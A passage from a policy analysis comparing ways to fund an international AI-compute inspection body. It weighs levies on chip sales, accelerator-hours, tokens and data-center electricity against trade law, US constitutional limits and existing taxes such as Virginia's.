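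A percentage levy favors buyers who get computing power cheaply, mostly companies that design their own chips, while a fixed sum favors those who pay a lot for it, including buyers of Chinese chips. Google would therefore prefer the percentage and Beijing the fixed sum, and negotiators would probably spend more time on this choice than the amounts at stake justify.

The gap between a percentage levy and a fixed charge per unit of computing capacity grows over time because chips keep getting cheaper per unit of capacity. Capacity sold has been growing about 2.5 times a year, while Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 2.1 times in the past year. If both rates continued, a levy that raised $500 million this year would raise about $1.05 billion next year as a percentage and about $1.25 billion as a fixed charge. The fixed charge would also rise every year as a share of the price.

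Neither form matches a budget that stays roughly the same, so the treaty should set the budget and derive the rate from it. Each year the oversight body would calculate the rate by dividing its approved budget by the capacity sold the year before. The $14 charge would fall to $5.60 if capacity sold grew 2.5 times, and rise to $28 if it halved. Resetting the rate would also prevent inspectors from gaining from a boom in the industry they inspect. However, no rate would raise money if a halt stopped chip sales altogether.

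Sellers could reduce a percentage levy by shifting revenue to untaxed products. Nvidia sells chips, networking equipment, complete racks, software and cloud services, often to the same customer. If only the chip were taxable, Nvidia could charge less for the chip and more for the networking equipment. This would save it very little at a rate of 0.13%, but auditors would still have to examine how it divided the price of each contract.

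A fixed sum per unit of capacity avoids arguments about price but requires a legal definition of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures H100-equivalents by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform, whereas the draft treaty described earlier uses 16-bit operations. The choice usually makes little difference, but Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is an exception. It counts as 0.26 of an H100 in the 8-bit measure but about 0.35 based on reports of its 16-bit speed, which would make the levy on it about a third higher.

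Peak operations also miss some of what makes a chip useful. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with an increase of only 2.6× in raw 8-bit compute. The gap comes from improvements such as faster memory and better links between chips, which help a model answer users but add no operations per second. Designers would pay nothing extra for these improvements under a levy on operations. That is tolerable at $14 a unit, but a levy high enough to influence chip design would need a better measure.

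On balance, a fixed sum per H100-equivalent suits an oversight body better, because officials could calculate it from the chip register that the treaty drafts already require.

### Chips with no sale price

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. Together they accounted for about 27% of the capacity in Voronoi's count. A levy that missed them would lose that share of its base and give every large AI company a small incentive to stop buying from Nvidia.

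A levy on chip sales could still reach Google's TPUs, because Broadcom handles their physical design, orders them from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7 that costs Broadcom around $5,000 to make. Amazon's chips are harder to tax because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs and pays outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip for help. The only figure available is a unit cost of roughly $4,000 for a Trainium2. A percentage levy on that cost would charge Amazon about $8 per H100-equivalent, compared with $33 for a company that bought H100s.

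One remedy is an imputed price, which the tax office works out as if a sale had taken place. Under US law, a manufacturer that uses a product subject to certain excise taxes already owes the tax as if it had sold the product, based on what similar goods sell for. But it is hard to decide which goods are similar. If the tax office started from the $5,000 cost of a TPU v7, the price would be $12,500 with Broadcom's margin of about 60%, or $20,000 with Nvidia's margin of about 75%. Even outside estimates of the price Google actually pays range from $8,000 to $13,000.

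Sales to outside customers may settle some of these arguments by creating a market price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) on chip ownership notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to other customers such as Anthropic. But more companies are designing their own chips. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100.

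A per-unit charge makes all of this unnecessary. Google would declare how many TPUs it had received, and the tax office would multiply that number by 2.3 and then by $14. The legislature would only have to specify that the levy falls due when a designer first sells a chip or puts it to use, and whether Google or Broadcom pays, so that neither could claim the other owed it.

### Chinese accelerators as a separate base

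Chinese chips are a small part of the world total, and outsiders know much less about them. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei sold 600,000 Ascend 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B in 2025, which together equal 530,000 H100-equivalents. At the prices in Epoch's database, those sales total about $15 billion. Cambricon adds about 110,000 chips and $0.9 billion.

On those volumes, China would owe about $21 million a year at 0.13%, or about $8 million at $14 per H100-equivalent. Both sums will grow, since Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its 910C output in 2026 and Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips. But China's contribution would still be small next to the American designers', and Washington might object that US companies were paying for inspections in China. The reply is that buyers may bear much of the cost and that, by Epoch AI's count of chip imports, 72%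 of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, against about 10% in China.

No outside office could assess the Chinese levy, because Huawei's chip volumes have to come from analysts, and the estimates differ too much to base a tax bill on. For 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips that China could produce without foreign parts. Cambricon, a listed company, does state in its annual report how many chips it sold.

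China would therefore have to declare its own production and collect its own levy, and the oversight body would check the declaration against its chip register and what it finds on visits to data centers. Including China matters more for verification than for revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. A levy that covered only American chips would leave the body without an independent check on most of the new capacity there.

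### The US government's cut of sales to China

The closest thing to a real levy on AI chips is a deal the US government made with Nvidia and AMD in August 2025. In April the government had banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weakened version of the company's main product, and of a comparable AMD chip. It then reversed the ban but withheld the export licenses. On August 6 President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive agreed that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from these sales. Trump had first asked for 20%. The Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, cites an estimate that the deal would raise about $2 billion.

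That would have matched the upper illustrative budget, from sales of only about $13 billion. But the money depended on two governments continuing to allow the trade. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that Washington had not published a regulation to put the 15% share into effect. Sales of the H20 never recovered. In December 2025, Trump announced a replacement under which Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved customers in China and the US government would take 25%.

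In January 2026 the administration turned that share into an import tariff. A presidential proclamation put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, on national-security grounds. H200s bound for China would first travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, so customs officers could collect the duty when they arrived. The proclamation exempted chips for American data centers, which make up most of the market, and raised the possibility of broader semiconductor tariffs later.

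The rate was nearly 200 times what the lower budget needs, and it applied to sales that may not happen. In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumed no data-center compute revenue from China. A levy to fund inspectors should instead charge a very low rate on every sale.

The Tax Policy Center raises two other objections that would apply to an international levy. If a government can choose which products and companies pay, firms have a reason to lobby for exceptions. Sellers can also avoid a charge on one destination by selling to a middleman elsewhere, though this is less of a problem if the charge is the same for every destination.

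### What US and trade law allow

The US Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center thinks this may be why neither the companies nor the administration called the 15% share a tax. The payment is hard to call voluntary if a company cannot get a license without it.

The Supreme Court has applied the rule strictly, even to small charges. Until 1998 exporters paid a harbor maintenance tax of 0.125% of the value of their cargo, almost exactly the rate that would raise $500 million from accelerators. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* the Court struck the tax down for exports. The government had defended it as a user fee, but the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor. A fee that matched the cost of inspecting each shipment would have a better chance of being upheld. However, a separate statute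 forbids the Commerce Department from charging for processing export licenses, so Congress would have to amend it.

Congress has more freedom with a general excise, a tax on a type of good wherever it ends up. The Court has allowed such taxes on goods that are later exported, as long as they apply to all the goods alike and before export begins, but it has not allowed them on the export sale itself. A levy due when a chip leaves the factory would therefore be safer than one due when Nvidia invoices a foreign customer. Many of Nvidia's chips go from Taiwan to foreign buyers without entering the United States. These are arguably not exports "from any State", though chips from TSMC's plant in Arizona would be.

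Import duties face a different obstacle, the Information Technology Agreement, which was concluded at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. Its members promised to remove customs duties and similar import charges on products such as semiconductors and computers. More than 80 WTO members have joined, including the United States, China and Taiwan, and many of them widened the list of products in 2015. A permanent import levy on chips would break that promise, even at 0.13%. WTO rules contain a security exception, and the United States relied on national security for its 25% tariff, but a treaty would start badly if every member had to justify it as an emergency.

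The agreement does not cover domestic taxes. Under general WTO rules, a country may tax imported chips as long as it taxes its own chips at least as heavily, and it may collect the tax at the border. The same rules allow most export taxes, but China gave them up when it joined the WTO, except on a short list of goods that does not include chips. Neither of the two countries that matter most would therefore be able to charge an export fee.

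The remaining option is an excise on every accelerator, domestic or imported, at the same rate per H100-equivalent. The United States could charge it on chips sold or put to use inside the country, which would cover Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's customers. China could do the same with Huawei's chips, and other members could charge it on the chips they import. This would shift part of the collection from designers to importers, so there would be more than six payers. Members would also have to credit any levy already paid, or a chip shipped from an Arizona factory to a data center in Japan could be taxed twice.

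## A levy on accelerator-hours

A levy on accelerator-hours would charge for each chip as long as it stays in service, whereas a chip levy charges only once, when the designer sells the chip or first puts it to use. An hourly levy could therefore still raise money if chip sales stopped. Cloud companies already record these hours for every customer they bill, but the hours would be harder to track on chips that nobody rents.

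### How the levy would appear on an invoice

Cloud providers charge by the hour for each type of machine, and their software records the time from when a customer switches a machine on until the customer gives it back. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari lists what else providers record for billing and fraud detection, including the type of accelerator, the network that connects the chips, and the power they draw. Ansari rates these records as usable for oversight today. But each provider sees only its own customers, and no billing system covers the chips that a company runs on its own premises.

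The levy on each line of the invoice would be:

levy = hours × capacity weight × rate

The capacity weight is the chip's computing power in H100-equivalents, for example 1 for an H100 and 0.32 for the older A100. Without the weight, a customer could cut the levy by moving the same job to fewer, faster chips.

Suppose a university rents 256 H100s for 30 days and 128 A100s for 10 days. The two rates below would roughly fund the lower and upper illustrative budgets.

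| Item | Accelerator-hours | Weight | Weighted hours | Levy at 0.14 cents | Levy at 0.57 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 H100s for 720 hours | 184,320 | 1 | 184,320 | $258 | $1,051 |
| 128 A100s for 240 hours | 30,720 | 0.32 | 9,830 | $14 | $56 |
| Total | 215,040 | | 194,150 | $272 | $1,107 |

If the provider charged $2 an hour for an H100 and $1 for an A100, the rental would cost about $399,000. The levy would add less than 0.1% at the lower rate and less than 0.3% at the higher one.

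### Which hours to charge

If a developer reserves 1,000 H100s for a year and runs them 60% of the time, it reserves 8.76 million accelerator-hours and uses about 5.26 million. The provider usually bills for the whole reservation, because it cannot rent the chips to anyone else.

Charging only for busy hours would require officials to have logs of what happens inside customers' machines, though it looks fairer and resembles a fuel tax, which drivers pay only when they drive. Officials would also need to define "busy", since a chip waiting for data from a slow network is switched on but does little arithmetic. Owners would have a reason to understate their busy hours. Inspectors have to watch idle chips as closely as busy ones, because a developer could start an undeclared training run on an idle cluster overnight.

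To charge for hours available, officials would only have to multiply the number of chips by the hours in the year. They would get the number of chips from the register in the treaty drafts, and nobody would have to look at a customer's work. The operator would owe the levy on every chip, including those it failed to rent out, and could add the cost to its invoices. An operator that took chips out of service for months could ask inspectors to seal them, which would stop the charge. In practice this version is an annual fee per chip, and calling it an hourly levy mostly helps providers pass it on to customers who rent by the hour.

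A levy set as a percentage of rental revenue would be the easiest to add to existing invoices, since the provider already knows the price. But auditors would have to separate the price of the chips from that of the storage, software and support sold with them, as with Nvidia's bundled sales. Levy revenue would also fall when rental prices fell, even if inspectors had just as many chips to monitor.

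A levy that applies only to AI is hard to administer because the same accelerators can also render films, model the climate or simulate molecules. A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would deny a tax break to data centers that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, but Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that it does not explain how to measure that share. Software can help identify AI work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

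Charging every accelerator regardless of its use would be simpler. A climate center with 1,000 H100-equivalents would owe about $12,500 a year under the lower budget, and a government that objected could refund the charge.

### What a chip can certify about its own use

Some researchers would rather have the chip record its own usage. Ansari describes three designs. The first spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which deducts from a usage allowance as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure between the chip and the outside world, where it can monitor all instructions and data. It is easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and it might slow the chip down.

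The cheapest option is to use the counters already built into chips. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. An honest operator can therefore use the counters to measure how hard a chip worked, but an inspector who doesn't trust the operator can't rely on the readings as proof.

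No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists, according to one assessment that Ansari cites. Another estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in early 2027, regulators could not rely on the meters before mid-2032, and perhaps not until 2035.

A levy on hours available can start without trustworthy meters. Inspectors would need to confirm that a chip exists, its type and its location, all of which they can check on a visit. Meters matter much more if the levy depends on hours used.

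### The size of the base

The installed stock has to be estimated from sales. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were around 9 million H100-equivalents, as estimated earlier, and were doubling every nine months. If sales had always grown at that pace, total sales through September would be about 4.85 times that quarter's, or 44 million H100-equivalents. Some of those chips are still waiting for a data center and some of the oldest are out of use, so 40 million is a reasonable working figure. That stock is available for about 350 billion weighted hours a year.

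Rental prices are less certain because large customers negotiate in private. In 2025 an H100 rented for roughly $2 to $4 an hour, depending on the provider and contract length. Newer chips usually cost less per unit of capacity, and long contracts are cheaper, so the table uses an average of $1 per H100-equivalent-hour. The other assumptions are that chips are busy 60% of the time and that companies rent a third of the capacity from others.

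| Base, per year | Size | Rate for $500 million | Rate for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 350 billion weighted hours | 0.14 cents an hour | 0.57 cents an hour |
| Hours used | 210 billion weighted hours | 0.24 cents an hour | 0.95 cents an hour |
| Rental value of all hours available | $350 billion | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| Revenue from outside customers only | $117 billion | 0.43% | 1.7% |

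The hours-available row is the most reliable because it depends only on the estimated stock of chips. It gives a levy of $12.50 a year per H100-equivalent for the lower budget and $50 for the upper one. If the stock estimate is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the $12.50 could be anywhere from about $8 to $19. The other rows also depend on guesses about prices, idle time or the share of chips for rent, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

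The annual fee of $12.50 is close to the one-time charge of $14 on chip sales because the industry is growing so fast that one year's sales nearly match the whole stock of chips. If sales slowed, the stock would become the larger base, and a levy on hours would need a lower rate than a levy on sales.

### Companies that rent from themselves

Google runs its own models on its own TPUs, so there is no rental invoice to tax. A levy on rented chips alone would miss most chips and reward companies for buying their own. That would favor the largest developers, since small ones usually have to rent.

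The most developed answer is *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper that Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff published for Senator Ron Wyden on August 6, 2026. It proposes an excise tax on the gross receipts of US data centers at a "low single-digit rate", paid by whoever operates the data center and sells its services. For the largest operators, tax officials would also calculate a deemed minimum, an estimate of what the data center would have earned by selling its computing to an unrelated customer. They would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment and a year's rent, wages and electricity, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

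Say a company spends $1.3 billion a year on a data center, counting one year's share of the equipment, and charges its own AI division only $200 million for it. With a 15% margin, the deemed receipts would be about $1.5 billion. At a rate of 3%, the tax would be about $45 million instead of $6 million. (The margin and the rate are only for illustration, since the white paper fixes neither.)

The minimum would apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data-center assets, and to any facility where a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-center services uses more than half of the site. The second condition targets technology companies that have someone else own the building. Staff would exempt small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies, and would reduce the tax on facilities with equipment from before 2024.

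A fixed sum per hour needs none of this, just as a per-unit charge on chips needs no sale price. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would owe $1.25 million a year under the lower budget, whether it rented them out, lent them to a subsidiary or used them itself. Like the Wyden plan, a levy on hours should name the operator as the payer, because the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company using them are often different.

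The revenue would go to American workers and communities, not to inspectors. Wyden released draft legislation on October 23 to create the excise and remove several data-center tax breaks, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

### Thin margins

The main objection to taxing revenue is that a company owes the tax even if it makes no profit. Michel (2026), in *Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, uses an example from the Tax Foundation. A $1 billion data center has revenue of $220 million and a pretax margin of 15%, so its pretax profit is $33 million. A 3% tax on revenue costs $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing federal, state and local taxes already take 80% of the profit, the new tax would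 take the rest. If the margin were 10%, total taxes would exceed profits in four of the 12 places Michel examines.

Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation make the same point with a 4% rate, which could take 40% or even 200% of a company's net income, depending on its expenses. Michel adds that the tax would burden the least profitable operators most. If the largest companies are also the most profitable, as the white paper's case for taxing them suggests, it would burden them least.

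The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the operator absorbs the whole tax. While demand for computing exceeds supply, operators could probably pass much of the tax on to customers. The Santa Clara result also comes more from the 80% that other taxes already take than from the new 3%. The exemption for small local operators would help some low-margin companies, but not a mid-sized cloud company that rents to the giants. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the excise in comments on August 31, three days before Michel's article, and suggested adding a federal tax on data centers' energy use.

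The problem is much smaller for a levy that funds inspectors. At a rate of 0.14% of revenue, Michel's example data center would pay about $310,000, or 1% of its profit. Funding the upper budget would take about 4% of its profit at a 15% margin and 6% at a 10% margin. Exempting compute that companies supply to themselves would make Michel's objection much more serious, because the upper budget would then require 1.7% of revenue, which is 11% of the data center's profit at a 15% margin and 17% at a 10% margin.

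### Customers in another country

When a laboratory in Germany rents accelerators in Texas, the United States could collect the levy from the operator, or Germany could collect it from the laboratory. The oversight body receives the same amount either way, as long as both countries belong to the agreement and pass the money on. Collecting in the country where the chips are is easier, because the register records their location.

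The levy is harder to apply when the chips are in a country outside the agreement, but members could charge their own residents for computing they buy there. Wyden's staff left data centers abroad for later consideration but set a rule for data centers in space. Services sold to American customers from orbit would be taxable, and the customers would have to withhold tax from their payments if the operator claimed to be foreign. Members could require the same withholding on payments to data centers in non-member states.

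Some state and local governments already tax cloud services based on where the customer is. Chicago treats access to someone else's computer as a kind of lease, so its lease tax applies when customers in the city use a remote server, wherever the server is. The customer owes the tax, and the provider normally collects it. The city raised the rate from 11% to 15% at the start of 2026, and Maryland has charged 3% on many data and IT services since July 2025. Chicago's rate is about a hundred times the rate needed to fund the lower budget from a tax on the rental value of all accelerators. These taxes show that providers can identify where their customers are and add a local charge to the invoice. But they cover all kinds of cloud services and collect nothing from a company that uses its own servers.

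A charge that applied only to foreign computing would look like an import duty. In 1998 the members of the WTO agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they kept renewing that moratorium until it lapsed in March 2026. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members met without agreeing to restore it. A group of 67 members has a separate e-commerce agreement, whose parties promise not to charge each other such duties. In July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning that agreement's status in the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements.

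The moratorium's lapse gives members more freedom to tax computing at the border, but a compute levy should not depend on it. Members could restore the moratorium at any meeting, and they never agreed whether it covered the service itself or only its transmission. The moratorium did not prevent domestic taxes, so a levy that treated a rented chip in Texas and one in Frankfurt alike would have been allowed before the lapse, subject to each country's commitments on foreign providers of computer services.

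### Token taxes

A token tax applies further downstream than a charge on accelerators, when a finished model reads a request and writes an answer.

The main bill in Congress is Representative Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced on August 6, which would link the tax to unemployment. Leddy reports that the revenue would go into a trust fund for jobs in fields such as child care, education and construction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a May 2025 interview with Axios that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model should go to the government. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) also lists the investor Mark Cuban and Senator Warren as having proposals.

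In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing AI services when people consume them and taxing the equipment that produces them. They think the first can raise money without discouraging investment, provided the tax falls on final users. By that standard an accelerator-hour levy is the worse tax, because it charges companies for something they use in production. The harm would be slight at a fraction of a cent an hour, but it would be a good reason not to use the same levy to replace lost income taxes.

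Counting tokens is awkward because developers split text in different ways, so two developers could owe different amounts for the same sentence. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token. Under the scheme in *Token Taxes* (2026), auditors would first check the reported counts from outside the system, then apply standard rates, and finally inspect the system itself, with cloud providers as intermediaries. These audits would take far more work than counting chips.

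A fixed charge per token would also become too large relative to the price as tokens get cheaper. The AI Daily Brief estimates that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. A $1 tax on a million tokens that cost $10 would be 10% of the price. After one such year, those tokens would cost five cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price. A percentage of revenue, like Amodei's 3%, avoids this problem, but the tax base then depends on what each company charges for its model. The newsletter also warns that American businesses would switch to foreign providers.

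Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* raises the option of taxing inputs, such as cloud use, because companies can book their AI revenue in countries with low taxes. Taxing inputs would also raise money for an oversight body while developers are training models and have no tokens to sell. A token tax would collect nothing from a company that spent a year on an enormous training run and never released the result, though inspectors would have more reason to visit that company than almost any other. Under a levy on accelerator-hours, the company would pay from the first day of the run.

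## A levy on data-center electricity

Accelerators run on electricity, which a meter at the edge of the site already measures. Officials could therefore collect a levy on it without knowing a chip's price or capacity, or how many hours a customer rented it. But the meter also counts the electricity used for bank transfers, streamed video and stored photographs, so although electricity is the easiest of the four bases to measure, it is the least closely tied to AI.

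### Meters and bills

Utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a one-kilowatt machine uses in an hour, and governments have long taxed electricity use on that basis. Under the Code of Virginia's *Electric Utility Consumption Tax*, the state has taxed every consumer since 2001, at about 0.16 cents per kWh for the first 2,500 kWh a month. Virginia's utilities therefore already have the billing systems that a levy on data centers would need.

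Few of the meter readings are public, though. The International Energy Agency calls data on the sector "patchy" (IEA 2026), and its analysts had to infer Amazon's electricity use from its water use. A tax office could demand the electricity bills, but it would have more trouble measuring the use of a cluster in a university basement, because such a cluster usually shares a meter with the rest of the building.

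### How much of the electricity goes to AI

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 and about 1.7% of the world's total. The IEA projects 950 TWh for 2030. Consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

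These growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much electricity AI-focused sites use. Total consumption rose by about 70 TWh in 2025. If AI-focused sites had caused all of that growth, their use would have risen from 140 to 210 TWh, so 210 TWh is close to an upper limit. Other data centers' use almost certainly grew too, and if it grew by 10%, AI-focused sites used about 110 TWh, or 23% of the total. The IEA's projections for 2030 imply about the same growth for the other sites, which makes 110 TWh the better guess.

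On a base of 200 TWh, raising $500 million would take a quarter of a cent per kWh.

| Base | Electricity a year | Rate for $500 million | Rate for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 0.10 cents per kWh | 0.41 cents per kWh |
| AI-focused sites, 2025, upper limit | 210 TWh | 0.24 cents | 0.95 cents |
| AI-focused sites, 2025, best estimate | 110 TWh | 0.45 cents | 1.8 cents |
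| All data centers, 2030 | 950 TWh | 0.05 cents | 0.21 cents |
| AI-focused sites, 2030, from the best estimate | 330 TWh | 0.15 cents | 0.61 cents |

If a data center pays 8 cents per kWh, the best-estimate rates would add about 6% to its power bill for the lower budget and 23% for the upper one. These percentages are much higher than the 0.13% levy on chips, but electricity is a small part of what AI costs. The IEA puts the cost of building a cutting-edge AI data center, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. At the highest rate in the table, the levy on a kilowatt of load running all year would be about $160, at most 0.4% of that cost.

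Charging every data center would allow the lowest rate, but sites not focused on AI would pay more than three-quarters of the money. A bank with a steady load of five megawatts (MW) would owe about $45,000 a year toward inspections of an industry it may have little to do with. The bank could afford this but could fairly object, and legislators would hear the same complaint from hospitals, broadcasters and phone companies.

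### Isolating AI use in law

A size threshold is the simplest way to narrow the base. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) covers sites equipped for at least 1 MW of power and cooling. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026), a bill in the California Senate sets its threshold at 20 MW, and Florida has ended its sales tax exemption for data centers below 100 MW.

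A data center's size is a poor guide to how much AI computing it does, however. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, so one MW supplies about 700 of them. The treaty drafts would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of that size needs only about 22 kilowatts. Virginia's threshold would therefore miss many of the clusters that inspectors have to visit, while a large video service with hardly any accelerators would pay in full.

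Separate meters for the rooms that hold accelerators would track AI use more closely than a single meter for the whole data center. Power use in these rooms is distinctive. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The load at AI sites can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. An inspector could check that the metered circuits feed every rack in the chip register. The readings would still include power for accelerators that render films, and would miss power for ordinary processors in other rooms that prepare training data.

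Alternatively, operators could declare what share of their electricity goes to AI. This needs no new equipment, but it gives operators a reason to understate the share. A 100 MW site running at 90% of its maximum load would owe $3.6 million a year at 0.45 cents per kWh, and declaring an AI share of 40% would save it $2.1 million. Nobody has a good method for checking the declared share, and critics found the same problem in Senator Warner's 20% test.

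The law could combine the two approaches by charging a large site for all its electricity unless the operator installs sealed meters on its accelerator rooms. A company that mostly stores video would have a reason to pay for the meters, and officials would not have to judge companies' declarations.

### Overhead and on-site power

Cooling, lighting and power conversion use part of a data center's electricity. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Suppose two sites each run 100 MW of computers all year, one with a ratio of 1.1 and the other with 1.5. At a quarter of a cent per kWh of total electricity, the first would owe $2.4 million and the second $3.3 million for the same computing. Such a levy rewards efficient cooling, but it also penalizes old buildings and hot climates. Metering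 only the computing equipment would remove the difference, but it would require installing and inspecting more meters.

Electricity that companies generate for themselves is a bigger problem. To avoid waiting for a grid connection, American developers are planning on-site gas plants, and satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may serve data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It finds that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load it serves. If the 15 to 27 gigawatts are capacity rather than load, they could supply very roughly 80 to 180 TWh a year, or 8% to 19% of all data-center electricity in 2030.

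A levy based on utility bills would miss electricity generated on site and give companies another reason to leave the grid. The law therefore has to charge for all electricity used, whatever its source, and require a meter on each on-site generator. The California bill would instead tax the natural gas that large data centers burn for power. Gas companies already meter their deliveries, so their records could also reveal undeclared generators. Solar panels use no fuel, so they would need their own meters.

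### The charge per unit of work

A fixed charge per kWh raises less money per unit of computing with each generation of chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s at their peak speed would use about 390,000 kWh and incur a levy of about $1,800 at 0.45 cents per kWh. On a chip that needed half the electricity, the levy would be about $900, but inspectors would have the same run to examine.

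Computing capacity sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused sites grew 1.5-fold in 2025. At those rates, the levy per H100-equivalent would fall by about 40% a year. The levy on a given AI task would fall faster, since the IEA finds that the energy needed for such a task has dropped at least tenfold a year. Total electricity use has still risen because there are more users and because video generation and long tasks by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

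Revenue would therefore probably grow as long as the industry did, and resetting the rate each year could keep revenue in line with the budget. The reset would not change how companies share the cost. Developers with older or less efficient chips, as many in China have, would still pay more for the same computation than developers with Nvidia's latest chips, so Beijing would have good reason to prefer a charge per H100-equivalent.

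### The IMF's proposal and what followed

In 2024 Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed a tax on data-center electricity to curb carbon emissions and air pollution. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the rate as 5.2 cents per kWh. The tax would raise about $25 billion a year, or 50 times the lower illustrative budget, if data-center electricity consumption stayed at the IEA's figure for 2025.

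Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would unfairly penalize data centers that run on clean energy and push companies to move abroad. The first objection is strong against a tax meant to cut pollution, but it has little bearing on a levy that funds inspectors, who have to check a training run whatever its power source. The strength of the second depends on the rate. A rate of 5.2 cents would add 65% to a power price of 8 cents, whereas a levy on all data centers could raise the lower budget at 0.10 cents.

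No country has adopted the IMF's rate, but several governments have begun to tax data centers' electricity more heavily. Sweden and Norway have ended reduced electricity-tax rates for data centers, and Finland was due to do the same in July 2026, according to *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026), a note for the data-center research firm Uptime Institute. In the United States, Senator Warren has called for a federal tax on data centers' energy use, and Virginia has passed a state tax.

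### Virginia's tax

Virginia was the first US state to tax data centers' energy use, according to a claim by its governor that Donnellan reports. The tax came out of a dispute over a sales tax exemption for data-center equipment, which saved operators about $1.94 billion in fiscal year 2025. The state Senate had voted to end the exemption early. In June it floated a different charge, a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centers' diesel generators, which Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) says would have raised $582 million in fiscal 2027. Officials could have counted the generators without reading any meter, but the fee would not have depended on how much electricity a site used.

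Lawmakers settled on a tax of 1.1 cents per kWh from July 1, 2026 through June 2028, and kept the exemption. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the result as essentially what industry lobbyists had asked for. Virginia still gives data centers about three times as much through the exemption as it can keep from the tax.

The tax applies to all the electricity a data center consumes, including on-site wind and solar power, and does not single out AI. Buildings that mainly provide internet access or other communications services are exempt. Anybody who owns, operates or occupies a data center can be liable. In a shared building, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax on that electricity, and whoever is responsible for an on-site generator owes the tax on what it produces. A landlord with one account for 20 tenants therefore owes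 the whole amount and has to recover it through the leases.

The State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, collects the tax every month. Utilities add it to the operator's bill as a separate line. Operators that generate their own power file a monthly return and report their usage each quarter to the state's environmental agency, which checks the figures with the commission. A 100 MW site at 90% load owes about $8.7 million a year.

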